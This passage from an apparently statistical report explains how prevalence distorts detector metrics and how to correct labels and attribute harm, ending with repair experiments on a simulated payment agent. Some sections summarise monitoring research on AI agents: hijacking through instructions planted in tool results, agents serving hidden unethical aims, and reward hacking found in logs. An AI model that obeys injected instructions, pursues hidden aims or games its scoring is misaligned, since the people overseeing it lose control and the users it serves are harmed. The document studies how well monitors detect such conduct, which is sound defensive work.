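In the last row the reviewers still mislabel 990 honest claims, but now the detector has flagged all 990 too, perhaps because both relied on the same out-of-date register. The flags look twice as reliable as they are, and the detector seems to find twice as many frauds as a perfect one would.

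### Correcting the count

If the auditor knows how often the reviewers err, there is a standard way to correct the total, which the epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests. The share of cases that reviewers label positive, called the *apparent prevalence*, is made up of real targets they recognise and non-targets they mislabel:

apparent prevalence = sensitivity × true prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true prevalence)

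Solving for the true prevalence gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

true prevalence = (apparent prevalence + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The sensitivity and specificity here are those of the reviewers. In the example, the estimate is (0.0189 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.0089 ÷ 0.89, or 1%, which is correct.

The formula can also be applied to a subset of the cases, such as the flagged claims, but it assumes that reviewers make mistakes at the same rate on those claims as on all the others. When the reviewers err independently of the detector, they label 28.8% of the flagged claims as fraud, and the formula corrects this to the true PPV of 31%. When they share the detector's errors, they label 62.5% as fraud, and the formula changes this to 69%, which is even further from the truth. The formula also corrects only the count, so the auditor would know that about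 890 of the labels are surplus but not which ones.

When targets are rare, the estimate depends heavily on the specificity the auditor assumes for the reviewers. If the auditor thought it was 99.5% when it was really 99%, the estimate would be 1.6%. If the auditor thought it was 98%, the estimate would be −0.1%, which is impossible. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier to decide whether items from two reviewers of a scientific paper were similar, and it sets negative estimates to zero. The classifier had a specificity of 96.8%, so any apparent rate below 3.2% becomes zero. That specificity came from 94 hand-checked pairs, and one more mistake among them would have lowered it by a percentage point.

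Reviewers' error rates can also differ between groups. Suppose that 1% of claims are fraudulent both among people who fill in the form in their first language and among people who don't, but that reviewers recognise only 97% of the honest claims in the second group, because more of those forms contain mistakes. They would label 3.9% of that group's claims as fraud. An auditor who corrected both groups with the 99% figure would report fraud rates of 1% and 3.2%, a threefold difference caused entirely by reviewer error.

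### Checking only the flagged cases

Agencies usually investigate only the flagged cases, which is sensible for catching fraud but gives an auditor incomplete information. Checking all 2,880 flags gives the PPV exactly but no information about sensitivity, because every missed fraud is among the 97,120 claims that nobody opened. Someone who calculated sensitivity from the checked claims alone would get 100%, since the detector flagged every fraud among them. Medical statisticians call this *partial verification bias*, and *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) treats it as a missing-data problem, with the true outcome missing for everyone who wasn't checked.

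Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, show how to work out what can be concluded from partly checked results without assuming anything about the rest. The method is to calculate the figure as if the unchecked cases were all right, and again as if they were all wrong. For the benefits agency, this gives a sensitivity anywhere between 1% and 100%.

A random sample of the unflagged cases narrows the range. Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, set out the method for algorithms that search hospital records for patients with a given condition. Reviewers read the chart of every patient that the algorithm flags and a random sample of the others, and then scale up:

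estimated missed targets = number of unflagged cases × share of the sample that turn out to be targets

estimated sensitivity = true flags ÷ (true flags + estimated missed targets)

If the agency sampled 1,000 of its unflagged claims, it would expect to find about one fraud. Finding one would give the correct sensitivity estimate of 90%, but finding two would give 82%, and more than a third of such samples would contain none. For a sample with no frauds, a bound from Tang and colleagues would allow as many as 355 missed frauds, and so a sensitivity as low as 72%. They also suggest reviewing a small pilot sample first and then, if the missed cases cluster among patients the algorithm scored as higher risk, using the remaining reviews on those patients. In their simulations, this improved precision when the missed cases clustered but helped little otherwise.

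Their method assumes that the reviewers are always right, which matters a great deal when targets are rare. Reviewers with 99% specificity would mislabel about ten of the 1,000 sampled claims, so ten of the roughly eleven "missed frauds" they reported would be honest claims. Scaled up, those ten become 970 nonexistent frauds, and the detector's sensitivity appears to be 44%. Fixing this takes little work, because only the eleven claims need a second, independent reading.

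Missed targets can also differ from the ones a detector catches. About 95% of the postings that Farahat's model flagged were remote according to their text, so the model would have passed the usual check of its flags. But it missed 55% of the postings that employers had listed as remote. It caught short advertisements that mentioned remote work at the top and missed long ones that mentioned it once. The missed postings paid about 8% more than otherwise similar ones that the model caught. If a fraud detector similarly misses the larger frauds, an auditor who values each missed fraud at the average loss from the caught ones will underestimate the harm.

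### When the label records the wrong thing

Every label can be accurate and still describe something other than what the agency cares about. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) call this difference *target variable bias* in *Ground(less) Truth*. Developers who want to predict medical need may predict the cost of care instead, and those who want to predict reoffending may predict re-arrest, because those are the figures on file. But a patient who can't get treatment costs little, however ill, and police don't arrest everyone who offends.

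Guerdan and colleagues identify five sources of this bias. *Outcome measurement error* is the mismatch just described between the outcome of interest and its recorded stand-in. The other four arise only when the decision can affect the outcome. *Intervention effects* occur when acting on a case changes how it turns out. *Selective labels* are outcomes that staff can observe only after one of the possible decisions. For example, a court learns whether a defendant reoffends on bail only if it grants bail. *Selection bias* occurs when past decisions depended on people's characteristics, so that some groups are over- or under-represented in the data. *Confounding* occurs when an unrecorded factor, such as a remark on the phone, influenced both the past decision and the outcome.

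The effects of intervention matter most when dividing harm between wrong flags and the decisions made on them. If a nurse responds to a sepsis alert in time and the patient never becomes seriously ill, the patient's record may show an alert but no sepsis. An auditor who relies on the record will count the alert as false, so the detector will look worse as the hospital gets better at responding to alerts.

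Testing against the recorded labels cannot reveal that they record the wrong thing. Guerdan and colleagues recommend other checks, including training a model on one recorded outcome and seeing how well it predicts other outcomes that experts consider relevant. They also describe the Oracle Test, a thought experiment from earlier research on child welfare, which involves imagining a model that predicts the recorded outcome perfectly and asking what would still be wrong. For the benefits agency, such a model would predict which claims investigators record as fraud, so it would reproduce their mistakes and their habits about whom to investigate. This kind of test is uncommon. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) write in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that most deployed prediction systems are tested for predictive accuracy but not held accountable for whether they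 improve people's lives.

### When the reviewer is an AI model

Human reviewers are expensive, and researchers increasingly use language models to label cases, mostly to judge the answers of other models. The same arithmetic applies. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply the Rogan–Gladen formula to these judges, estimating the judge's error rates from a *calibration set*, a smaller set of cases that people have also labelled. They show that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. For a judge with the benefit reviewers' error rates, the two kinds of mistake cancel out at a prevalence of about 9%, and at any lower prevalence the raw count is too high.

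*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the total without estimating the AI model's sensitivity or specificity. The model labels everything, people label a random sample, and the analyst subtracts the model's average error in that sample from its overall result. If the model labels 1.89% of all claims as fraud, and its rate in the sample is 0.89 percentage points above the human one, the estimate is 1%. A refinement called PPI++ weights the model's labels, and the weight falls towards zero when they add little information to the human ones.

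*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for yes-or-no labels and large samples, PPI is at least as precise as Rogan–Gladen, and PPI++ with the best weight is the most precise of the three. On real votes about which of two chatbots had answered better, the 90% confidence intervals for the win rate were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++. With Rogan–Gladen they were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which is nearly useless for a rate that must lie between 0 and 1.

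The formulas of Chen and colleagues also show what happens when targets are rare. Suppose that an AI model with the reviewers' error rates labels all 100,000 claims, and people correctly label a random 2,000 of them. The typical error (standard deviation) of each estimate of the 1% fraud rate would be:

| Method | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.22 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.26 |
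| PPI | 0.24 |
| PPI++ with the best weight | 0.17 |

Rogan–Gladen and plain PPI give worse estimates here than ignoring the AI model would. The model makes 1,090 mistakes on data containing 1,000 frauds, so the correction is at least as hard to estimate as the fraud rate itself. PPI++ helps about as much as 1,400 extra human labels would, although in practice the analyst would have to estimate the best weight from a sample containing about 20 frauds.

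Studies with more common targets have also found modest savings. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another on a text benchmark. Correcting the judge would have needed fewer human labels than checking answers directly in only 6 of the 56 pairings, and in none on a benchmark with images. Lee and colleagues assessed seven judges on a set of chatbot comparisons, and none beat human labels alone, though one judge did on an easier benchmark. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), a study of AI judges of occupational tasks, found that estimates combining human and AI labels had little bias but wider intervals than estimates from human labels alone at every budget. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents a software package for these corrections, sets a minimum of 15 human-labelled items. That is too few for a target with 1% prevalence, because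 86% of random samples of 15 would contain no target.

Lee and colleagues show that PPI is biased if an auditor tries to solve this by building a calibration set in which half the cases are frauds. Rogan–Gladen remains unbiased as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. In the benefits example, plain PPI with such a set would estimate a fraud rate of 6.4%.

A judge's error rates can differ between the models it grades. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions, with a third model as the judge. The better model was ahead by 4.8 percentage points. The judge's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind, and the Rogan–Gladen correction, with one set of error rates for both models, put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded any lead. The judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for the better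 model. PPI++, with separate calibration for each model, got the direction right but overestimated the lead at about 15 points. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus one, separately for each group compared. Rogan–Gladen divides by this number, so when it is close to zero, a small mistake in the error rates becomes a large one in the result.

All these corrections assume the human labels in the calibration set are correct. They can remove the AI model's errors, but if the labellers worked from an out-of-date register, the corrected figure will be just as out of date.

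### Blaming the wrong stage

An agency that uses the perfect detector and suspends on every flag does no harm. An auditor who trusts the reviewers' labels will nevertheless count 100 wrongful suspensions and 990 missed frauds. At the earlier harm values of 10 for a wrongful suspension and 20 for a missed fraud, the total is 20,800, almost as much as the 21,800 of real harm under the agency's present detector. Since flags that matched the labels would remove the whole amount, the auditor will attribute all of it to identification and recommend a better detector. If the vendor then retrained the detector until it reproduced the labels, it would flag 990 honest people and miss 100 frauds, and the agency would do real harm of 11,900.

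The same labels can make the policy look bad. Suppose that the present detector and the reviewers make the same 990 errors, and that the agency phones each flagged claimant before suspending anyone. The callers clear 80% of the honest people, including 792 whom the reviewers wrongly labelled as frauds. Judged by those labels, the callers have let 792 frauds through, at a cost of 15,840. The auditor will attribute this loss to the verification step, and the agency might well stop making the calls.

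In both examples the errors are in the records, and an auditor can find them by investigating the disagreements before assigning any harm. The perfect detector and the labels disagree on 1,090 claims, about 1% of the total. Second reviewers with the same error rates, working independently of the first and from a different register, would agree with the detector on about 1,070 of them.

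## Benchmark tests of detectors at realistic prevalence

A benchmark with correct labels can still be unrealistic if targets are more common in it than in real use. Researchers usually collect as many targets as they can, because a handful gives only a rough estimate of how many a detector misses. Targets therefore often make up a third or a half of the cases, so the benchmark overstates the PPV, as it did for the detector in the worked example.

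A language-model agent calls tools such as e-mail or payment services, and an attacker can hijack it by planting instructions in the text that a tool returns. Several groups have built detectors that read the record of an agent's tool calls and flag hijacked sessions. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations of such detectors in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. Attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

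### Re-scoring a benchmark

Correcting for this needs no new data. If only the prevalence changes, the sensitivity and the false-positive rate stay the same, so an auditor can take both from the benchmark and put them into the formula for PPV with the prevalence expected in use. When a paper gives only the PPV and the share of targets in its test set, the auditor can work in odds instead (a PPV of 90% is odds of 9 to 1):

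PPV odds in use = PPV odds on the benchmark × prevalence odds in use ÷ prevalence odds on the benchmark

A detector with a PPV of 90% on a test set where half the cases are positive has a PPV of about 8% at a prevalence of 1%, because the odds that a flag is correct fall from 9 to 9 × (1 ÷ 99) ≈ 0.09.

Abbasi and colleagues re-scored several detectors this way on a set of 831 attacked and 825 unattacked sessions. One detector combined the names of the tools an agent called with features of its behaviour, such as how many calls it made. Another treated the calls as a sequence. The third, AlignmentCheck, is a released monitor that uses a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's request. The table gives each detector's PPV, calculated from its published sensitivity and false-positive rate.

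| Share of sessions attacked | Tools and behaviour | Sequence of calls | AlignmentCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 94% | 79% |
| 10% | 31% | 63% | 30% |
| 5% | 17% | 44% | 17% |
| 2% | 8% | 24% | 7% |
| 1% | 4% | 13% | 4% |

If 20 sessions in 1,000 are hijacked, the detector in the first column raises 203 alerts, about 15 of them correct. The sequence detector raises only 58 but misses almost a third of the attacks.

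Re-scoring also uses the data better than discarding attacked sessions until only 2% remain. An earlier version of the study discarded sessions this way, and its confidence interval for one detector was 2.46 times as wide.

The benchmark still has too few unattacked sessions to estimate PPV reliably at very low prevalence. Another detector in the study, which read the full text of each session, flagged none of the 825 unattacked sessions. Its PPV on the test was therefore 100%, but a true false-positive rate of 0.4% could have produced the same result. With that rate, its PPV could be as low as 77% at 2% prevalence and roughly 15% at 0.1% prevalence.

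### High scores and mostly false flags

The medical competition RARE25, described in *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026), built its scoring around this problem. Eleven teams developed software to find early cancerous changes in images of patients with Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that raises the risk of cancer. These patients have regular camera examinations to catch any cancer early. The teams trained their software on 3,095 images, 158 of which showed early cancerous changes, and the organisers tested it on 26,408 images that they had kept private.

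About 12% of the test images were positive, far more than doctors see in practice. The organisers therefore drew 1,000 random resamples, each containing all the normal images and one positive image for every hundred normal ones. They ranked the teams by PPV at the threshold where the software caught 90% of the positives. The winning entry, which combined 40 models, had a PPV of 32% on the full test set and 3.5% on the resamples, where no team reached 4%.

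The 90% requirement partly explains this. All the teams' software found the advanced lesions, but most of it did poorly on the faint ones. To catch nine lesions in ten, a team has to set its threshold low enough to include faint lesions, which also flags many normal images.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether a monitor can flag unethical conduct before it happens. It contains 1,000 descriptions of an agent carrying out a task, arranged in pairs. One version in each pair is honest, and the other serves a hidden unethical aim, such as rigging university admissions. The monitor sees only the steps before the first openly unethical one. The main score is F1, which combines PPV and sensitivity. On a set evenly split between the two versions, a monitor that flags everything gets an F1 of 0.667, and the smallest model tested scored exactly that in all five subject areas.

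The benchmark also reports PPV at a prevalence of 8% and the share of unethical cases missed. Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google, had a higher F1 than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (0.839 against 0.815), but its PPV at 8% prevalence was 35%. GPT-5.4 raised no false flags but missed 31% of the unethical cases. No model met the benchmark's standard for a useful monitor, which was a PPV of at least 70% with no more than 25% of unethical cases missed.

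The 8% figure is an estimate of the share of user requests to chatbots that are malicious, and *PreAct-Bench* acknowledges that this is only a stand-in for how often agents misbehave. PPV depends heavily on the prevalence chosen. Qwen3-30B, without its reasoning mode, came close to the bar at 8%, with a PPV of 89% and 27% of cases missed. Its PPV would be 49% at a prevalence of 1%.

### Rare targets or a poor detector?

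In November 2026, OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* described a study in which AI models searched the logs of other AI agents for misbehaviour. They caught about 98% of the reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in how its work is scored instead of doing the task. They also raised about three false alarms for every two real catches, a PPV of 40%.

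A ratio like this doesn't show whether the false alarms come mostly from the rarity of misbehaviour or from the auditors' errors. If the 98% applies to the same logs, and 1% of them contained misbehaviour, the auditors' false-positive rate was about 1.5%, which is respectable, and the false alarms come mostly from rarity. If 10% did, the rate was about 16%, and the auditors' errors are the main cause.

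*Low Cost Two-Stage Fabric Defect Detection at the Edge* (Hossen, Mistry and Kamal, 2026) presents a system built for small garment factories in Bangladesh. A lightweight program screens every image and forwards the suspicious ones to a slower, more capable detector, which should have little to do because defects are rare. In a test on 249 images, of which 20 (8%) showed a defect, the screener forwarded all 20 defective images and 113 of the 229 good ones. False alarms made up 85% of the forwarded images, and the slower detector had to examine more than half of the full set.

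Someone who saw only the 8% and the 85% might blame the rarity of defects. But the screener flagged 49% of the good fabric, and Hossen and colleagues show that this is the main cause by writing the forwarding rate as a sum:

share forwarded = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

True defects account for 8 percentage points of the 53% of images forwarded, and false alarms for the other 45. If defects fell to 1% of images, the share forwarded would drop only to 50%.

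An auditor can run the same check on any detector by changing one thing at a time. The next table shows what happens when targets become common and the detector stays the same, then when the false-positive rate falls to 1% and prevalence and sensitivity stay the same. The false-positive rates for Gemma3-27B and the RARE25 winner are calculated from their published PPVs.

| Detector | Prevalence | False-positive rate | PPV | PPV if half the cases were targets | PPV with a 1% false-positive rate |
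|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabric screener | 8% | 49% | 15% | 67% | 90% |
| Gemma3-27B as an agent monitor | 8% | 14% | 35% | 86% | 88% |
| Hijack detector (tools and behaviour) | 2% | 19% | 8% | 80% | 61% |
| RARE25 winner | 1% | 25% | 3.5% | 78% | 47% |

The fabric screener's problem is its false-positive rate. It would be poor even if half the fabric were defective, and a better screener would do well at the existing 8% defect rate. Rarity is a much larger part of the problem for the RARE25 winner, since more than half of its flags would be wrong even with a 1% false-positive rate. Jaspers and colleagues reasonably emphasise the difficulty of finding rare disease, but the software also flags a quarter of all normal images, far more than the 1% in the last column. The last two columns can't be read as shares of blame, because the two changes would remove many of the same false flags, as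 with the repairs to flags and policy in the benefits example.

A detector's false-positive rate also depends on its settings. Hossen and colleagues calculated a threshold that should have flagged about 1% of good fabric, but they used one 7.7 times lower, which they chose on the 249 test images to catch every defect. They never tested the higher threshold, so the 90% in the table assumes that the screener would still catch every defect at that setting. The test included only 20 defects, so the screener's true sensitivity could be as low as 83% even at the lower threshold.

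### What a low false-positive rate costs

Raising a detector's threshold lowers its false-positive rate but misses more true targets. How many more depends on how well the detector separates targets from non-targets at high scores. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) measured this tradeoff for language models that flag unsafe text or unsupported answers. They tested each model with and without written reasoning before its verdict.

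Reasoning generally improved accuracy. But when thresholds were set so that models flagged at most 1% of harmless cases, they usually found more of the targets without reasoning. A Llama-3-8B model trained to flag unsafe text caught 40.0% of it without reasoning and 13.8% with reasoning. If 1% of texts were unsafe, 29% of the model's flags at that threshold would be correct without reasoning and 12% with it.

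This happens because a model's scores tend to move toward certainty as it reasons, even when it is wrong. One model gave a harmless text a 9% chance of being unsafe at the start of its reasoning and 99% at the end. Without reasoning, wrong flags more often got middling scores, which a strict threshold can exclude. After reasoning, many wrong flags score as high as correct ones, so no threshold can remove them without also removing correct flags.

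In one exception, on a set of questions about Covid-19, a model called QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of unsupported answers with reasoning and 26.6% without it, again with at most 1% false positives. Reasoning had produced very few false flags there to begin with. Averaging the scores from the two modes raised the figure to 79.2%, and on the other question sets the average generally matched or beat the better mode. Asking the models to state their confidence as a number worked badly. On several sets of safety data, no threshold on that number caught any unsafe text within the 1% false-positive limit.

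All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. But *PreAct-Bench* reports similar results. Qwen3-30B missed 52% of the unethical cases with reasoning on and 27% without it, while its PPV barely changed.

### What re-scoring cannot correct

Re-scoring assumes that the targets and non-targets in use resemble those in the benchmark, which is often untrue. The hijack detector based on tools and behaviour flagged 12% of ordinary sessions but 39% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are easy to mistake for attacks. At the same 2% prevalence, its PPV would be 11.7% if all the unattacked sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all hard negatives. A PPV reported without describing the non-targets can therefore be off by a factor of three even when the prevalence is right.

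Detectors can lose more accuracy under new conditions. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of all the tools the detector had seen in training, to simulate a move to new software, its false-positive rate rose from 19% to 66%, and the sequence detector's rose from under 5% to 74%. The detector that made no false flags had learned quirks of the program that generated the test data. For instance, it treated the text "2026" as a sign that a session was harmless, because the text appeared in most harmless training sessions and few attacked ones. On a second benchmark, it distinguished hijacked sessions from harmless ones no better than chance.

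Even AlignmentCheck, which the researchers did not train on either benchmark, varied widely between the two. Running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 3.8% of the harmless sessions in one benchmark and 31% in the other, so its PPV at 2% prevalence was 32% on the first and 5% on the second. The RARE25 teams also saw unexpected differences between datasets. One team's model had an average ROC area of 0.946 on held-out parts of the training images and 0.771 on the organisers' separate development images.

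Operators can best measure a detector's false-positive rate on their own traffic. When targets are rare, a random sample is almost all non-targets, so an operator can estimate the rate without first finding many targets. Sensitivity is harder to measure, for the reasons given earlier about unflagged cases.

### Weighting the misses

Prevalence also affects how much a detector's misses matter. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly on the share of tests passed or failed. Such a score treats a failure on a rare kind of request as equal to a failure on a common one. They propose multiplying the failure rate by how often people make that kind of request:

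expected failures per request = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence of such requests

One study combines refusal rates on a benchmark of harmful prompts with prevalences from WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot conversations. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku refused 81% of the prompts for sexual content and 85% of those involving violence or extremism, so it looks about equally safe on both. But about 5.9% of real requests fell into the sexual category and 0.8% into the violent one. Per thousand requests of all kinds, the expected failures are about 11.5 for sexual content and 1.2 for violence, a tenfold difference.

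Yu and colleagues present this as a rough illustration. WildChat's users may not be typical, the models scored date from 2024 or earlier, and the calculation leaves out severity, so it doesn't show that sexual content is the larger danger. A benchmark prompt may also be much more extreme than an ordinary request in the same category. The refusal rate on harmful prompts measures sensitivity, not false positives, so a model that refused every request, including innocent ones, would have no expected failures.

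### Which metrics survive a change of prevalence

| Metric | Does it change with prevalence? |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes. It approaches the specificity as targets get rarer. |
| ROC area (AUC) | No. |
| Precision–recall area | Yes. A detector that guesses at random scores about the prevalence. |
| PPV at a fixed sensitivity | Yes, but the ranking of detectors stays the same. |
| Calibrated average precision | It is calculated for a stated prevalence, so results from different test sets are comparable. |
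| Sensitivity at a fixed false-positive rate | No. |

Accuracy is the least useful of these measures for rare targets, as the benefits example showed. One RARE25 team's model was 97% accurate on the team's held-out images, but its PPV at 90% sensitivity on those images was 9%.

The ROC area does not change with prevalence, so it does not show how often flags will be wrong when true cases are rare. The RARE25 winner had an ROC area of 0.920 on the full test set, yet 96 in 100 of its flags would be wrong. The ROC area also averages over every threshold, including many that would flag half the population. Most of the curve is irrelevant for a system that has to keep its false-positive rate under 1%.

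The precision–recall area averages the PPV over all levels of sensitivity. It is more informative about the flags, but it is not comparable across test sets with different shares of targets, and the ranking of detectors can also change with that share. The RARE25 winner had the highest area on the full test set (0.822), but in the resamples with one positive in a hundred, another team's model usually came first, with a median area of 0.532. When targets are that rare, even a modest false-positive rate makes the PPV very low, so the area depends mostly on whether the very highest-scoring cases are real targets.

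When detectors are compared by PPV at a fixed sensitivity, prevalence changes their PPVs but not their ranking, because the detector with the lower false-positive rate has the higher PPV at any prevalence. This metric suits a hospital that has decided it must catch 90% of lesions.

Calibrated average precision, which Siblini and colleagues proposed in 2020, is the area under the precision–recall curve at a prevalence the analyst chooses. The analyst calculates the PPV at each threshold for that prevalence, multiplies it by the sensitivity gained since the previous threshold, and then sums the products. The hijack detector based on tools and behaviour has a calibrated average precision of 0.523 at a prevalence of 10%, 0.232 at 2% and 0.156 at 1%, while its ROC area is 0.879 at all three.

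A summary score is useful for choosing between detectors. To estimate what share of a detector's flags will be correct, an operator needs its sensitivity and false-positive rate at the threshold they will use, and the numbers of targets and non-targets on which those rates were measured.

### From a PPV to an action

None of these tests includes the decision that follows a flag. The RARE25 winner had a PPV of 3.5%, so by the break-even formula, acting on every flag is justified if missing a lesion is at least 28 times as harmful as acting on a normal image. That may well be true for a second look during the examination and false for surgery. Jaspers and colleagues warn that frequent false alarms can lengthen procedures and reduce doctors' trust, but the competition tested software on stored images, with no doctor responding to the flags.

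Only 15% of the fabric screener's flags are correct (its positive predictive value, or PPV), but its false flags hurt nobody, because each one takes the slower detector only about 42 milliseconds to check. Gemma3-27B's PPV is more than twice as high, but if an operator shut down every agent session it flagged, about two in three of those sessions would have been honest work.

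## Experiments that repair one stage at a time

A benchmark test ends when the detector raises its flag, so it can't measure what the flag causes. A repair experiment runs the whole system. The experimenter takes a case that ended badly, corrects the output of one stage, and reruns the case without changing anything else. The drop in loss is the amount that correction would have prevented. In the benefits example, these amounts came from multiplying assumed error rates, but researchers who work with simulators and software agents can measure them by rerunning the case.

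A weaker design disturbs a system without repairing anything. In *SETA*, Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026) added fog, snow and blur to a railway inspection system's pictures and counted how often each of its models changed its output. One model finds objects beside the track, and five others read them, for instance to get the speed limit from a sign. The count shows which models are unstable in bad weather. But it also counts a change against the sign reader when the first model missed the sign and the sign reader never ran. Only correcting the first model and rerunning the system would show which model caused the error.

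### A payment agent with planted faults

Sharma, whose three-part split appears in the benefits example, ran a full repair experiment in September 2026. In each simulated episode, a customer has paid for an order but the payment may still fail, and a software agent must decide what to do before a shipping deadline. The agent learns what happened only from four systems, including the payment processor and a feed from the bank, and the messages that update them may arrive late, twice, out of order or not at all. A lost message can mislead the agent in the same way as a stale entry on a list of stolen cars, so the agent may act sensibly on what it sees and still lose money.

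Sharma first separated the faults by type, such as delays and duplicates, but recombining the types failed to reproduce the original pattern of deliveries in 199 of 240 episodes, because faults of one type can depend on faults of another. For example, two messages may swap places only because an earlier delay bunched them together. Treating each disturbed message as a separate fault solved the problem and gave an average of 7.6 faults per episode.

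To know the right answer in advance, Sharma took cases that a policy handled without loss, added known faults and checked that a loss appeared. The 545 planted episodes were of four kinds:

- In 169, a single fault caused the loss.
- In 126, two faults did harm only in combination, so repairing either one was enough. The false flag and the unchecked suspension in the benefits example have this structure.
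- In 70, either of two faults was enough alone, as with the misread plate and the order to stop every grey hatchback.
- In 180, no fault mattered, and the agent lost money through its own choices.

Every episode also contained harmless faults. Without them the task was trivial, and a rule that always named the earliest disturbed message scored 100%.

Sharma compared seven ways of finding the cause. The first two are rules of thumb, one picking the agent's last irreversible action and the other the first message that went wrong. The third tries alternatives to each of the agent's steps and ranks the steps by the loss avoided, but it can't change messages. The fourth repairs one message at a time, and the fifth looks for the smallest set of messages whose joint repair removes the loss. The sixth ranks steps and messages together by their separate effects. The seventh uses the three-part split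 to choose between the agent's decisions and the message faults, then divides the faults' share of the loss among the messages by Shapley value.

| Method | One fault | Two faults, both needed | Two faults, either enough | Agent's own error | Loss removed by the repair | Reruns per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blame the last action | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Blame the first stray message | 7% | 13% | 53% | 0% | 12.5% | 1 |
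| Vary the agent's steps only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 70.5 |
| Repair one message at a time | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 82.4% | 8.4 |
| Rank steps and messages together | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 82.4% | 78 |
| Smallest sufficient set | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.3 |
| Split, then Shapley | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 280.1 |

The first four columns of percentages give the share of episodes in which the method named the true cause.

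The method that could vary only the agent's steps identified the agent as the cause in all 365 episodes that were due to faults, and attributed $114,383 of loss to it. Sharma points out that this result was predictable without an experiment, since the method cannot identify a message as the cause.

The agent-only method's 0% for loss removed also follows largely from the way the study counts. Sharma treats only a restored message as a repair because, he argues, an operator can't repair a step the agent has already taken. In one episode, the network dropped the message confirming a payment, the agent never shipped, and the merchant lost $28. Under the agent-only method, the fix was for the agent to ship at once. Sharma accepts that this would have been better, but it is a poor explanation because the agent had no evidence at that point that the money had arrived. So the experiment shows that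 the method identifies the wrong cause, but it doesn't rule out that changing the agent's behaviour would have reduced the loss.

Repairing one message at a time failed wherever either of two faults was enough to cause the loss. Such cases were fairly rare outside the planted set. Among 320 episodes in which faults cost money, no single repair saved anything in 5.6%. The faults interacted in 27.8% of the 320 (95% confidence interval 23.3% to 32.3%), that is, the savings from separate repairs did not add up to the saving from repairing everything. The smallest sufficient set handled all of these cases with a couple of reruns each.

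### The same faults under four policies

Sharma also split the losses of four policies over the simulator's ordinary, unplanted episodes. He reports the parts as percentages. In dollars per episode they come to:

| Policy | Mean loss | Faults | Policy | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | $167 | −$11 (−6.8%) | $147 (88.0%) | $31 (18.8%) |
| Rule-based | $214 | $160 (75.1%) | $22 (10.2%) | $31 (14.7%) |
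| ReAct | $134 | $80 (59.3%) | $23 (17.3%) | $31 (23.4%) |
| Reference | $31 | $0 | $0 | $31 (100%) |

The rule-based policy follows a fixed procedure. ReAct is a common design for agents that alternate between checking something and choosing the next action, but here it is an ordinary program. The reference policy waits until a payment is final.

ReAct and the rule-based policy lose almost the same number of dollars to poor decisions, although these make up 17% of ReAct's loss and only 10% of the rule-based policy's. The percentages differ because faults cost the rule-based policy twice as much, so its decision losses are a smaller share of a larger total.

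The same fault process cost the rule-based policy $160 an episode, another policy $80 and the reference policy nothing, so the "faults" column partly measures how fragile each policy is. If an auditor first replaces the rule-based policy with the reference policy and leaves the faults in place, the loss falls from $214 to $31. The policy term is then $182, and repairing the messages afterwards saves nothing. Depending on which repair comes first, the same data attribute either 75% or none of the rule-based policy's loss to faults. Sharma reports only the 75% figure because his identity always repairs the messages first.

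The optimistic policy, which ships at the first sign of payment, has a negative "faults" term because lost messages sometimes kept it from shipping orders whose payments later failed. If every message had arrived, the policy would have lost about $11 more per episode.

The overall splits also depend on the mix of situations the simulator produces. Across the three policies other than the reference, faults accounted for 99% of the loss when a confirmation went missing, and policy accounted for 94% when a pending payment later failed. When the outcome came only after the shipping deadline, 95% of the loss was remainder, which no available policy could have avoided. A payment company with a different mix of situations would get a different split even with the same agent and the same network.

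Sharma acknowledges other limits. All the results come from one simulator, in which faults can hurt the agent only by corrupting what it sees. The alternatives to each of the agent's steps came from a list of seven. The experiments used no language model, and the four policies always do the same thing in the same situation, which makes the reruns exact.

### Rerunning an agent that does not repeat itself

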